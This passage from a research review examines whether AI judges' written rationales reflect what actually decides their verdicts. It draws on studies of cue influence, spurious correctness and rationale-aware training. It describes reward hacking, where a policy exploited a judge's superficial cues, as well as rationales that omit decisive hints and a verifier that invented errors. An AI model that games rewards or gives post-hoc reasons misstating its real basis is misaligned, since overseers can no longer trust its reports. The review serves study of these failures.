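The stability came mostly from ties. Under the evidence-first protocol, judges called between 82% and 94% of the pairs equal, depending on the judge, with or without labels. Under the basic prompt, they never called a tie. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs marked 94 and 92 of them as ties, so a tie was usually the right answer. But a judge that calls nearly everything a tie would also look unaffected by labels. To show that the protocol improves judgment, the researchers would need to test it on pairs with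 a modest real difference and check that the judge still finds it.

Wording explains some of the ties. Without labels, listing the criteria alone raised the share of ties from zero to between 71% and 84%, even though the judge still gave its verdict first. With labels, the share under this verdict-first prompt fell to between 7% and 22%, while the evidence-first protocol kept nearly all of its ties. This difference is the best evidence that writing notes first helps.

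It doesn't show that the verdicts depend on the notes. The printed prompt tells the judge to use only the locked notes, but the judge can still see the summaries and their labels, so it could base its verdict on them directly. It also sees the labels while it writes the notes, so a label could bias the evidence before the notes are locked. A stricter version would hide the labels until the notes were finished and then remove the summaries, leaving the notes as the judge's only source.

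### An omission is not proof of irrelevance

Cue studies often treat reasoning that doesn't mention the cue as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object that a short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so reasoning that omits the cue may only be incomplete. In their question-answering experiments, described earlier, the usual test labeled at least 80% of the small models' chains of thought unfaithful because they didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when the researchers replaced those chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and up to 60% in one. The answers that changed had depended on the reasoning, even though it didn't mention the hint.

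They also separate the hint's direct effect from the part that passes through the written reasoning. For a judge, let *x* be the prompt without a cue and *x′* the prompt with it, and let *r* and *r′* be the rationales the judge writes in each case. The effects on the probability of choosing A are

direct effect = p(A | x′, r) − p(A | x, r)

indirect effect = p(A | x, r′) − p(A | x, r),

averaged over many cases.

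Suppose, in the notebooks example, that a label credits Answer A to an expert (the numbers here are invented). Without the label, the judge chooses A with probability 0.05. Adding the label but keeping the original rationale raises the probability to 0.10, a direct effect of 0.05. When the judge writes a new rationale with the label in view, it produces "A sets out its steps more clearly, so A is better," which doesn't mention the expert. Pasting that sentence into the prompt without the label raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.65, an indirect effect of 0.60. Most of the label's influence therefore passes through the rationale.

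In the experiments, the direct effect was generally larger when the hint gave the answer in the prompt's metadata, while the indirect effect was larger when black squares marked the answer. With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's reasoning lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

The measure doesn't identify which part of the text influences the judge. In the example, it could be the remark about clarity or, as in the earlier experiments on closing statements, just the words "A is better".

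Another of their arguments is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentions the hint. If *c* of *n* samples mention it, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With a hint attributed to a professor, the figure for Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at 16 samples. They take the steady rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint all along and only sometimes mentioned it. But the formula rises with *k* whenever any sample mentions the hint. A model that did so 13% of the time, at random, would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. Someone who reads a single rationale would still miss the hint in most cases.

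The objection doesn't hold for the rationales in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, which came after the verdict and so had no indirect effect. The need to be brief doesn't do much to excuse Claude 3 Haiku's rationales either, because even a short summary should include the factor that decided most of the cases.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

The converse test changes something that should move the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 500 medical conversations from HealthBench, each with a criterion written by a clinician. For each conversation, Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each response as a pass or a fail. These are the results for the 493 usable pairs:

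| Satisfying response | Violating response | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 186 | 37.7% |
| Fail | Pass | 88 | 17.8% |
| Pass | Pass | 107 | 21.7% |
| Fail | Fail | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge could distinguish the two kinds of response only slightly, passing 59% of those meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. It gave the expected pair of verdicts 37.7% of the time. If it had assigned verdicts at the same rates without regard to which responses belonged together, it would have done so about 36% of the time.

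Flaws in the responses may partly explain these results. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote medical answers meant to meet or break a clinician's criterion, and the 88 pairs with reversed verdicts suggest that it didn't always succeed, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The paper lists a sampling temperature of 1 for its queries. If the judge ran at that temperature, some verdicts would also have changed by chance.

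Bagaria and colleagues then kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Llama. In most of the other cases, the response failed both the original criterion and its opposite. Failing both can be correct. For example, if one criterion requires the response to recommend seeing a doctor and its opposite requires advising against it, a response that doesn't mention doctors should fail both. The reversal test works only if every response must satisfy exactly one of the two criteria.

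*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes better edits, rewriting scientific sentences so that they claim more than the evidence supports. The instructions forbid changing any number or finding, adding phrases such as "this study", or altering the tone, and they require the length to stay nearly the same. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge has probably missed the overclaiming, since little else in the sentence changed.

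None of this reveals whether a written rationale helped. The Qwen judge returned pass or fail labels, and the researchers didn't examine any reasons.

### Replacing the law behind a verdict

A rationale often names the rule that supposedly decided the case. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether verdicts follow such rules by having seven open models decide legal questions. The models had to reason first, name the legal authority they relied on, and then give a verdict, though they weren't grading another model's output. The researchers kept the facts of each case and replaced the authority. For example, they might ask a model whether a prisoner's treatment violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

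The authority in question appeared in 66.7% to 100% of the models' outputs. The verdicts changed with the authority less often, in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases on European human rights law and US Supreme Court topics, and in 43.3% to 50.0% on confidentiality agreements. For comparison, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of the human rights verdicts.

An unchanged verdict is often correct, though. The same facts may violate neither article, or both. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the right answers differ. Even there, a model that applies the law but makes mistakes won't always change its verdict. If it answers each question correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, the verdict changes when it gets both questions right or both wrong:

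a² + (1 − a)².

The table compares this expectation, using each model's accuracy on the original sample, with the changes the researchers observed.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Expected changes | Observed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 48% |
| Human rights | Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 57% | 53% |
| Supreme Court topics | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 72% | 33% |
| Supreme Court topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 87% | 52% |
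| Confidentiality agreements | Qwen3-8B | 77% | 64% | 67% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 51% | 50% |

Ordinary errors are enough to explain the missing changes on confidentiality agreements but not on Supreme Court topics, where three of the four results fall well short of what the models' accuracy would predict. This comparison is rough because the samples are small, with about 30 cases for each court task and 10 to 12 for the agreements.

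A fourth task produced the lowest rates, between 0% and 21.7%, and these are the least worrying. The models had to choose the legal holding that fit an excerpt from a court decision. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone. They acknowledge that the name may have been redundant rather than ignored. If the remaining text was enough to choose the holding, a careful lawyer wouldn't change the answer either.

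### When one true reason is not enough

Correcting a flaw that a rationale names can leave the verdict unchanged, even when the flaw was a real reason for it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this problem in explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. A language model correctly explained that their assets were too high, but if the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would still be turned down.

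In six of the seven rule systems tested, when a denial had several reasons, fixing any one of them was almost never enough to reverse it. Twenty language models wrote explanations of such denials. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% named nothing the person could change to get a different result. The models were explaining decisions made by fixed rules, so the reasons that applied were known exactly, whereas nobody has a list of the reasons behind an AI judge's score.

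Suppose the question in the notebooks example also asks for the price per notebook, and only Answer B gives it. The judge writes that A gets the discount wrong and chooses B. It still chooses B after an experimenter corrects A's arithmetic and final price. The discount error may have mattered a lot in the first run, since either flaw was enough for A to lose. The experimenter should therefore also test A with both flaws corrected, and then with each corrected separately. If A loses only when the price per notebook is missing, the rationale left out a sufficient reason for the verdict. If A loses even with both flaws corrected, something else is deciding the verdict, perhaps the order of the answers.

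## Correct scores with wrong or contradictory reasons

Researchers can also compare a judge's reasons with the reasons people gave for preferring the same answer, without changing the judge or its input. This measures whether the judge's reasons are sound, but not whether its score depends on them. Still, if a judge repeatedly reaches the right verdict for bad reasons, something else may be producing its verdicts, and the pattern of which ones it gets right and wrong gives some clues about what that is.

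Another model usually checks the judge's reasons, and it is much more accurate when it can compare them with a human critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labeled 49 critiques from AI judges as correct or flawed. When asked directly whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the label 73% of the time, GPT-5-mini 49% and GPT-4o-mini 27%. When the models instead compared the critique's core points with those in a person's critique of the same two answers, agreement rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is small, but the gains for the two weaker models are far too large to be due to chance.

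### How many of the human reasons a judge finds

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, used this kind of comparison to build a score called rationale consistency. They started with HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs with experts' written preferences and reasons. GPT-5 turned the reasons for 1,000 pairs into checklists of three to seven separate points (4.4 on average), keeping concrete faults and dropping general impressions.

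Each judge listed its five most important reasons and then gave a verdict. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, scored from 0 to 1 how fully those reasons covered each point on the checklist. A reason could count toward only one point, so a judge gained nothing by writing one broad reason that touched on everything. The formula is

rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ (Sₖ / nₖ),

where N is the number of pairs, nₖ is the number of points on the checklist for pair k, and Sₖ is the total score under the best one-to-one matching of reasons to points.

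In one example, a user asked for ads for a product called Tips that told people to play in advance and stayed within 100 characters. The experts preferred Response B, noting in their checklist that Response A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B. The smaller model praised B's emoji, clear labels and a heading that reads "Under 100 Characters", but it didn't count the characters, and it scored 0 out of 4. The larger model checked the length, noticed that A never names the product and that B leaves out playing in advance, and scored 3 out of 4.

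Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini picked the preferred answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar gap. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. All of the models are at least about a year old, so current judges may do better.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean that a judge reaches a correct verdict for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that acts as though it shares its developers' goals during training while pursuing different ones. The experiment doesn't test whether o3-mini was hiding anything.

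People might not score very high on these checklists either, so the judges' ceiling of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean that even the best ones miss most of what matters. Each checklist can combine comments from several experts. In another printed example, a user insists that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized a colleague, and the checklist lists three faults in one of the answers: an unsupported quotation, a failure to reject the user's claim, and an irrelevant discussion of metaphor. In the quoted comments, one of the three experts mentions only the quotation, and so would have scored 0.33 on a checklist based partly on their own comment. The format also limits the score, because a judge with five reasons can cover at most five points of a seven-point list.

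The models' ranking is more trustworthy than their absolute scores. Replacing Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1 as the matching model barely changed the results. On 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators, the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85).

### Spurious correctness

Rationale consistency averages over all pairs, including those the judge got wrong. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked only at correct verdicts and measured

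spurious correctness = (correct verdicts whose rationale fails the check) / (all correct verdicts).

The check compares the judge's rationale with a reference rationale. A checking model first picks out the factors in the reference that decided the comparison, then looks for them in the judge's text. A rationale fails if it misses a key error, contradicts the reference or makes only a vague claim, such as that one answer is "more detailed". It doesn't have to repeat every point. These are some of the results, in percent:

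| Judge | HelpSteer3, accuracy | HelpSteer3, spurious correctness | RewardBench 2, accuracy | RewardBench 2, spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 92.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 92.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 93.1 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 90.2 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 91.9 | 18.9 |
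| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 90.6 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 88.5 | 36.7 |

These judges are almost equally accurate, but their rates of spurious correctness differ by a factor of ten on HelpSteer3 and by more than twenty on RewardBench 2. RRM-32B, a reward model trained specifically for judging, is as accurate as Qwen3-14B, but its reasons are much worse.

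Gemini 3 Pro's first place deserves some suspicion, because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the references and did the checking. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of three human experts into one reference. For RewardBench 2 and a third benchmark, PPE-Preference, it had no human comments, so Lai and colleagues told it which answer had won and asked it to explain why. This arrangement favors judges that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, most of all Gemini 3 Pro itself.

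The researchers compared the checker, Gemini, with people on 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against the human decisions (F1 combines the share of accepted rationales that deserved to pass with the share of deserving rationales that were accepted). That score is good but less impressive than it sounds, because a checker that accepted every rationale would have scored 0.75 if about 60% of them deserved to pass, as the table suggests. The test also did not measure how Gemini treats its own rationales.

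But favoritism doesn't explain the whole ranking. GPT-5 in thinking mode had lower spurious correctness than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks, even though the checker was also a Gemini model.

According to Lai and colleagues, models give better reasons when they think before answering. This holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2. On all three benchmarks, its thinking mode was slightly more accurate than its chat mode but had higher spurious correctness. One possible explanation is that the model finds the decisive fault in its thinking draft and then leaves it out of the rationale it prints. If so, the check penalizes a poor summary, and the judge's actual reasoning may have been fine.

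What counts as a wrong reason also depends heavily on the measure. Lai and colleagues found spurious correctness of 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how similar the same model's critiques were to human critiques from that collection, and found that 26.1% of its correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. Gemini 3 Pro passes Lai and colleagues' check on 94% of its correct verdicts, but no model in the Qwen team's study recovered much more than 0.4 of the human checklist. These two results are compatible, since a judge can find the fault that decides a comparison and still miss most of the smaller ones.

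### Why two-way choices invite lucky verdicts

Wang, Wang and colleagues also compared judging with mathematics. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check models' solutions to 500 competition problems against reference solutions, and found that correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. In judging, by contrast, the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small judge trained to reason.

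One of their examples compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge writes that both are factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The judge's verdict was right, but its rationale was wrong about the second answer's accuracy, which was the reason to prefer the first.

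The difference comes largely from the number of possible outcomes. A model that makes a mistake in a derivation is unlikely to reach a correct answer such as 4,087 by chance, but a judge that guesses between two answers will pick the better one half the time. Developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model must supply the answer, but they can't do the same with a comparison of two answers.

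Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs. It finds the real reason in 60 of them and chooses correctly. On the other 40 it guesses, gets 20 right, and writes a plausible reason each time. Its accuracy is 80%, but 20 of its 80 correct verdicts have wrong reasons, a spurious correctness of 25%. If the judge had to choose among four answers instead of two, it would guess right only 10 times, and spurious correctness would fall to 14%. With a thousand possible answers it would be under 0.1%.

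For a two-way choice, guessing produces as many right verdicts as wrong ones. If all of a judge's errors come from guessing, and *a* is its accuracy, then

spurious correctness = (1 − a) / a.

This gives a rough baseline for the published figures. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' tests on HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 82.1% accurate, so guessing would produce spurious correctness of 22%, close to the 26.1% they measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 80.4% accurate, so guessing would produce 24%, compared with the measured 33.6%. Lucky guesses could therefore account for most of the correct verdicts these two models reached with flawed critiques. The baseline assumes that all of a judge's errors are wrong guesses. If some errors come from being misled, fewer of the correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

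Spurious correctness can also be far below the guessing baseline. On PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human preference only 62.7% of the time. If all its errors had come from guessing, 59% of its correct verdicts would have been lucky, but its measured rate of spurious correctness was 1.6%. GPT-5 in thinking mode had a baseline of 55% and a measured rate of 6.9%.

Low spurious correctness doesn't rule out a post-hoc explanation. These models may have had good reasons for verdicts that many people didn't share, but a judge that picked a side at random and then wrote the best available case for it would also pass the check. Gemini wrote this benchmark's references in a similar way, justifying the winner after being given it. A capable model that has picked the same winner, by whatever means, will tend to find the same justification.

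### Errors that a judge names but barely counts

A judge can also find the right reason and give the wrong score. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. The judges had a reference solution and a scoring rubric, and had to analyze the student's steps before giving a score. For comparison, they also graded 224 solutions written by language models. The table gives percentages, and its last row shows the results for a human grader who re-marked 50 of the students' answers.

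| Grader | Exact score, students | Off by two points or more, students | Off by two points or more, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9 | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7 | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 48.7 | 43.4 |
| Second human grader | 82.0 | 0 | – |

One student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labeled this a "Major Error" and explained it correctly, but then gave 11 points out of 14, where the expert had given 2. Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general rule, and dropped a term from a sum. Gemini 3 Pro identified both errors but gave 10 points, where the expert had given 5.

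Both rationales agree with their scores, although they appear to contradict them. In the trigonometry case, Gemini wrote that it was giving credit for later steps that followed logically from the mistake, a rule many teachers use. In the sequence case, it deducted one point for the missing proof and three for the faulty sum, and the total is correct. But Gemini deducted the wrong number of points for these errors under the rubric.

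Mao and colleagues looked at the 64 student answers on which Gemini was off by two points or more. In 26, the main disagreement was over how severely to penalize an error. Another 20 involved gaps in the student's logic, and 18 involved missing steps or unusual presentation.

When Gemini had to verify the work in writing, in a separate phase before scoring, the share of scores off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Even with two graded examples from the same problem, it gave the exact score less than 40% of the time. The judge had already found the errors in cases like the two above, so asking it to check more carefully was unlikely to help much.

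A check for spurious correctness would miss this kind of failure because it tests whether the rationale mentions the decisive fault, and both of Gemini's rationales do. The judge might still choose correctly when comparing two answers, since it only has to decide which is worse. When the score itself matters, as it does for many rewards in training, someone also has to check how much each fault mentioned lowered the score.

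### Conflicts that a judge recognizes when asked

The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* had to decide whether the evidence on a claim supported it, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting, but a panel of three older models ruled that it refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96.

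Four newer judges made the same kind of mistake on 21% to 48% of 150 claims with conflicting evidence, even though the prompt included an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side and three worked examples of the "conflicting" label. The experimenter then showed each judge the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation, without its earlier verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained substantial support and substantial refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each.

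In a fresh conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Where their one-sided verdicts had been correct, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases, respectively, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything. The results for the other two judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 4, are hard to interpret because they often failed to report conflicts that they had identified the first time.

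So GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could usually identify the conflict, but that doesn't mean they had identified it when they gave the verdict, since the new question pointed directly at the feature they had missed.

The experiment described earlier, in which judges listed the evidence on both sides before ruling, gives better evidence of a contradiction within a single answer. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence against its own ruling in 18 of 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. The instructions said to preserve the conflict. Without that instruction, a one-sided verdict could be consistent with the listed evidence, since one side can be much stronger.

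Part of the judges' difficulty seems to be choosing any verdict that doesn't take a side. They also ruled for or against claims whose evidence the dataset labels insufficient, at rates from 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B. When asked about those claims in a fresh conversation, they rarely reported a conflict, so they could tell missing evidence from mixed evidence. All these figures come from runs with the models' thinking switched off or minimized, and more thinking might have caught some of the mistakes. Nobody independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels either, so some of the one-sided verdicts may have been reasonable.

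### Bad reasons may be the real ones

A bad reason can still cause a verdict. Suppose the judge in the notebooks example chooses B and writes only that B "sets out its steps more neatly". The rationale doesn't mention the discount error, so the verdict counts as spuriously correct. The judge may have guessed and made up a reason afterwards, or it may have detected the error by the direct route and failed to mention it. But neatness may also have decided the verdict, either directly or because the judge wrote that sentence and then based its verdict on it. In that case the rationale would be complete, even though neatness is a poor reason to prefer B.

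Guessing can't be the main explanation for RRM-32B's correct verdicts with failed rationales. Out of every 1,000 pairs in RewardBench 2, it judged 885 correctly, and about 325 of those verdicts had rationales that failed the check. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques. If we assume that the rationales for the 115 wrong verdicts would also have failed, RRM-32B missed the reference reasons in about 440 pairs and still chose correctly in 74% of them. A judge that was guessing would be right in about half. The same calculation gives 59% for Qwen3-14B.

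Something therefore led RRM-32B toward the better answer when its stated reasons missed the point. The real faults may have affected the verdict without appearing in the rationale. Superficial features that good answers tend to share, such as tidy formatting, could also have affected it. Some of the failed rationales may have given valid reasons that the references left out.

An experiment by Lai and colleagues makes superficial features the more likely explanation. They used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as judges to train two copies of Qwen3-8B with the same settings. The model in training received +1 when the judge preferred its answer to one written by another model, and −1 otherwise. A length limit kept it from winning just by writing more.

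The rewards rose steadily with both judges. The model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge also kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following. When RRM-32B was the judge, the model's scores on those tests collapsed.

The models in training received only RRM-32B's verdicts, so the collapsed model must have learned to produce something that moved them. If RRM-32B had been detecting the real faults without stating them in its rationales, its rewards should have been hard to raise without writing better answers. The results fit a judge that rewarded features only loosely connected to quality. These features were a useful guide on a fixed benchmark, where better answers tended to have them, but not after a model learned to produce them to raise its reward.

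Lai and colleagues also suggest that the model learned to exploit spurious cues. If RRM-32B praised those same cues in its rationales, then its shallow reasons were its real reasons. Its high spurious correctness would then reflect bad standards that it described fairly accurately, and someone who read the rationales before training could have foreseen the problem.

This is still a hypothesis. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in size and training as well as in the quality of their reasons, and RRM-32B may have rewarded cues that its rationales never mentioned. An experimenter could remove the features that RRM-32B's rationales praise from the collapsed model's answers and see whether the verdicts change. If they do, the experimenter could then restore the answers and remove the praise from the rationales instead, to test whether the verdicts depend on the written praise.

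## Training judges on their reasons

RRM-32B was rewarded in training for reaching the right verdict, whatever reasons it gave. Most projects that train a judge to reason before it decides use this outcome-only method.

### What a reward for verdicts leaves open

Sun and colleagues show formally why such training doesn't constrain the judge's reasons. If the judge receives a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise, its expected reward on an input is its probability of giving the correct verdict, averaged over the rationales it might write. Suppose three judges each choose B, the correct verdict in the notebooks example, 90% of the time. The first writes that A gets the discount wrong, the second praises B's neat layout, and the third accuses A of a spelling mistake it didn't make. All three receive 0.9 on average, so the reward doesn't favor the first.

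Training can raise this average by making the judge more likely to write rationales that lead to the right verdict, or by raising p(v* | x, r) for every rationale, good or bad. The second way weakens the verdict's dependence on the rationale, because the judge becomes more likely to reach *v\** whichever rationale it writes. Rewarding verdicts therefore improves the rationales only to the extent that the verdict already depends on them.

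Training a model on puzzles can make its answers depend more or less on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B outcome-only training on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure dependence, they cut the reasoning off after each token and averaged how far the probability of the final answer was from its probability with the full reasoning. Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 points. On tasks where the answer ended up depending little on the reasoning, a copy of the model trained to answer directly did about as well or better.

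If judges behave the same way, that is a bad sign, because a judge choosing between two answers is right about half the time by guessing and can gain at most 50 percentage points.

Outcome-only training can also make a judge's reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that it lowered rationale consistency, the share of the human experts' reasons that a judge recovers, from 25% to 21%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A second judge, which was also rewarded for its reasons, earned nearly the same outcome rewards throughout training, so the usual training curve did not show the decline.

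### A proof checker that could invent errors

In November 2025, DeepSeek described a judge for which this was a practical problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists any problems and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts had scored the training proofs. With *s* for the expert's score and *s′* for the verifier's, the first reward was

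R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If an expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier earned the full reward for answering 0.5, even if the error it described wasn't in the proof. Invented errors would do real harm here, because DeepSeek's proof-writing model revises its proofs using these analyses.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier on the ratings. A meta-verifier is a meta-judge, a model that evaluates another judge's rationale. This one checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, became a third factor in the reward:

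R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier rated the quality, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it, so 0.96 may be too high.

The unchanged accuracy is more informative. If invented errors had often led the verifier to a wrong score, removing them should have made its scores more accurate. Perhaps the verifier mostly scored proofs by the direct route and wrote up the problems afterwards. It may instead have invented errors mainly in proofs it was right to mark down. Replacing the analysis and asking for the score again would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

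DeepSeek also found a use for the analyses that works even if the verifier's score doesn't depend on them. To label new proofs automatically, it samples many analyses of each proof and runs the meta-verifier several times on each analysis that reports a problem. A proof gets a low label only if enough of the analyses that give it the lowest score pass a majority of their checks. An analysis that fails can't count toward the label, so this procedure makes the label depend on the written reasons. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced all human labeling.

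### Three rewards for better reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues also multiply two rewards, one for the verdict and one for the reasons:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome.

R_outcome is 1 if the judge gives the verdict that people preferred and 0 otherwise. A wrong verdict gets no reward, even if the reasons are good. R_rationale measures how well the judge's ordered list of reasons matches the experts' checklist. Each reason that matches a checklist point adds the share of reasons up to and including that one that have matched, and the total is divided by the number of points on the checklist. If the first and third reasons match points on a four-point checklist, R_rationale is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the second and third match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29, so the judge gets a higher reward for putting the important reasons first.

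Rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37% with this reward. The test used a different model for the matching than training did, which makes the result more convincing than DeepSeek's quality ratings. On creative writing, with different annotators, consistency rose only from 24% to 25%, but training on outcomes alone lowered it to 17%, so the added reward mostly prevented a decline.

The judges trained on reasons were also better at training other models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena Hard v2 when its rewards came from the judge trained with the combined reward, and 62.0% when they came from the judge trained with the outcome-only reward. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error ranges.

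Lai and colleagues use a stricter rule in their method, R-Align. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and a meta-judge finds that its rationale captures the main reasons in a reference, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the references, and GPT-OSS-120B was the meta-judge during training. The table gives percentages, with spurious correctness measured as before.

| Judge | Training | HelpSteer3, accuracy | HelpSteer3, spurious correctness | RewardBench 2, spurious correctness |
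|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.9 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 14.6 |

Outcome-only training made the larger judge slightly more accurate and its reasons clearly worse, but it hardly changed the smaller one. R-Align improved the reasons of both.

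The R-Align judges also did better than their outcome-only counterparts as reward models for training Qwen3-8B. The trained model averaged 61.7 over eight tests with the 14-billion-parameter R-Align judge and 59.4 with its outcome-only counterpart. With the smaller judges, it averaged 59.7 and 57.6, respectively. However, the smaller R-Align judge lowered the model's score on one instruction-following test from 32.0 to 26.9.

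In both projects, the judges learned from human reasons or a stronger model's explanations as well as the correct verdicts. The outcome-only versions lacked this extra information, which may explain some of the improvement.

The third method, DeCert, published in October 2026, needs no reference reasons. Sun and colleagues break a rationale into separate claims and use other models to score it on the three qualities introduced earlier. For soundness, each claim is treated as only as reliable as the weakest claim or inference it rests on. For coverage, a model lists the important differences between the two answers without seeing the rationale, and the score reflects how many of them the rationale addresses. Decision support measures how well the verdict holds up in the worst case that the verified claims still allow.

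A judge can raise its decision support score by going through every criterion, even if one error alone decided its verdict. For science questions, DeCert weights correctness at 0.40, following instructions at 0.25, completeness at 0.20 and clarity at 0.15. In the notebooks example, the rationale "A gets the discount wrong, so B is better" settles only correctness. In the worst case, A wins on the other three criteria, so B's margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which DeCert rescales to (1 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.40. If the rationale also establishes that the answers tie on those three criteria, the score rises to 0.70.

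The overall quality score *Q* is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Each sampled judgment then gets the total

(O + λQ) / (1 + λ), with λ between 0 and 1,

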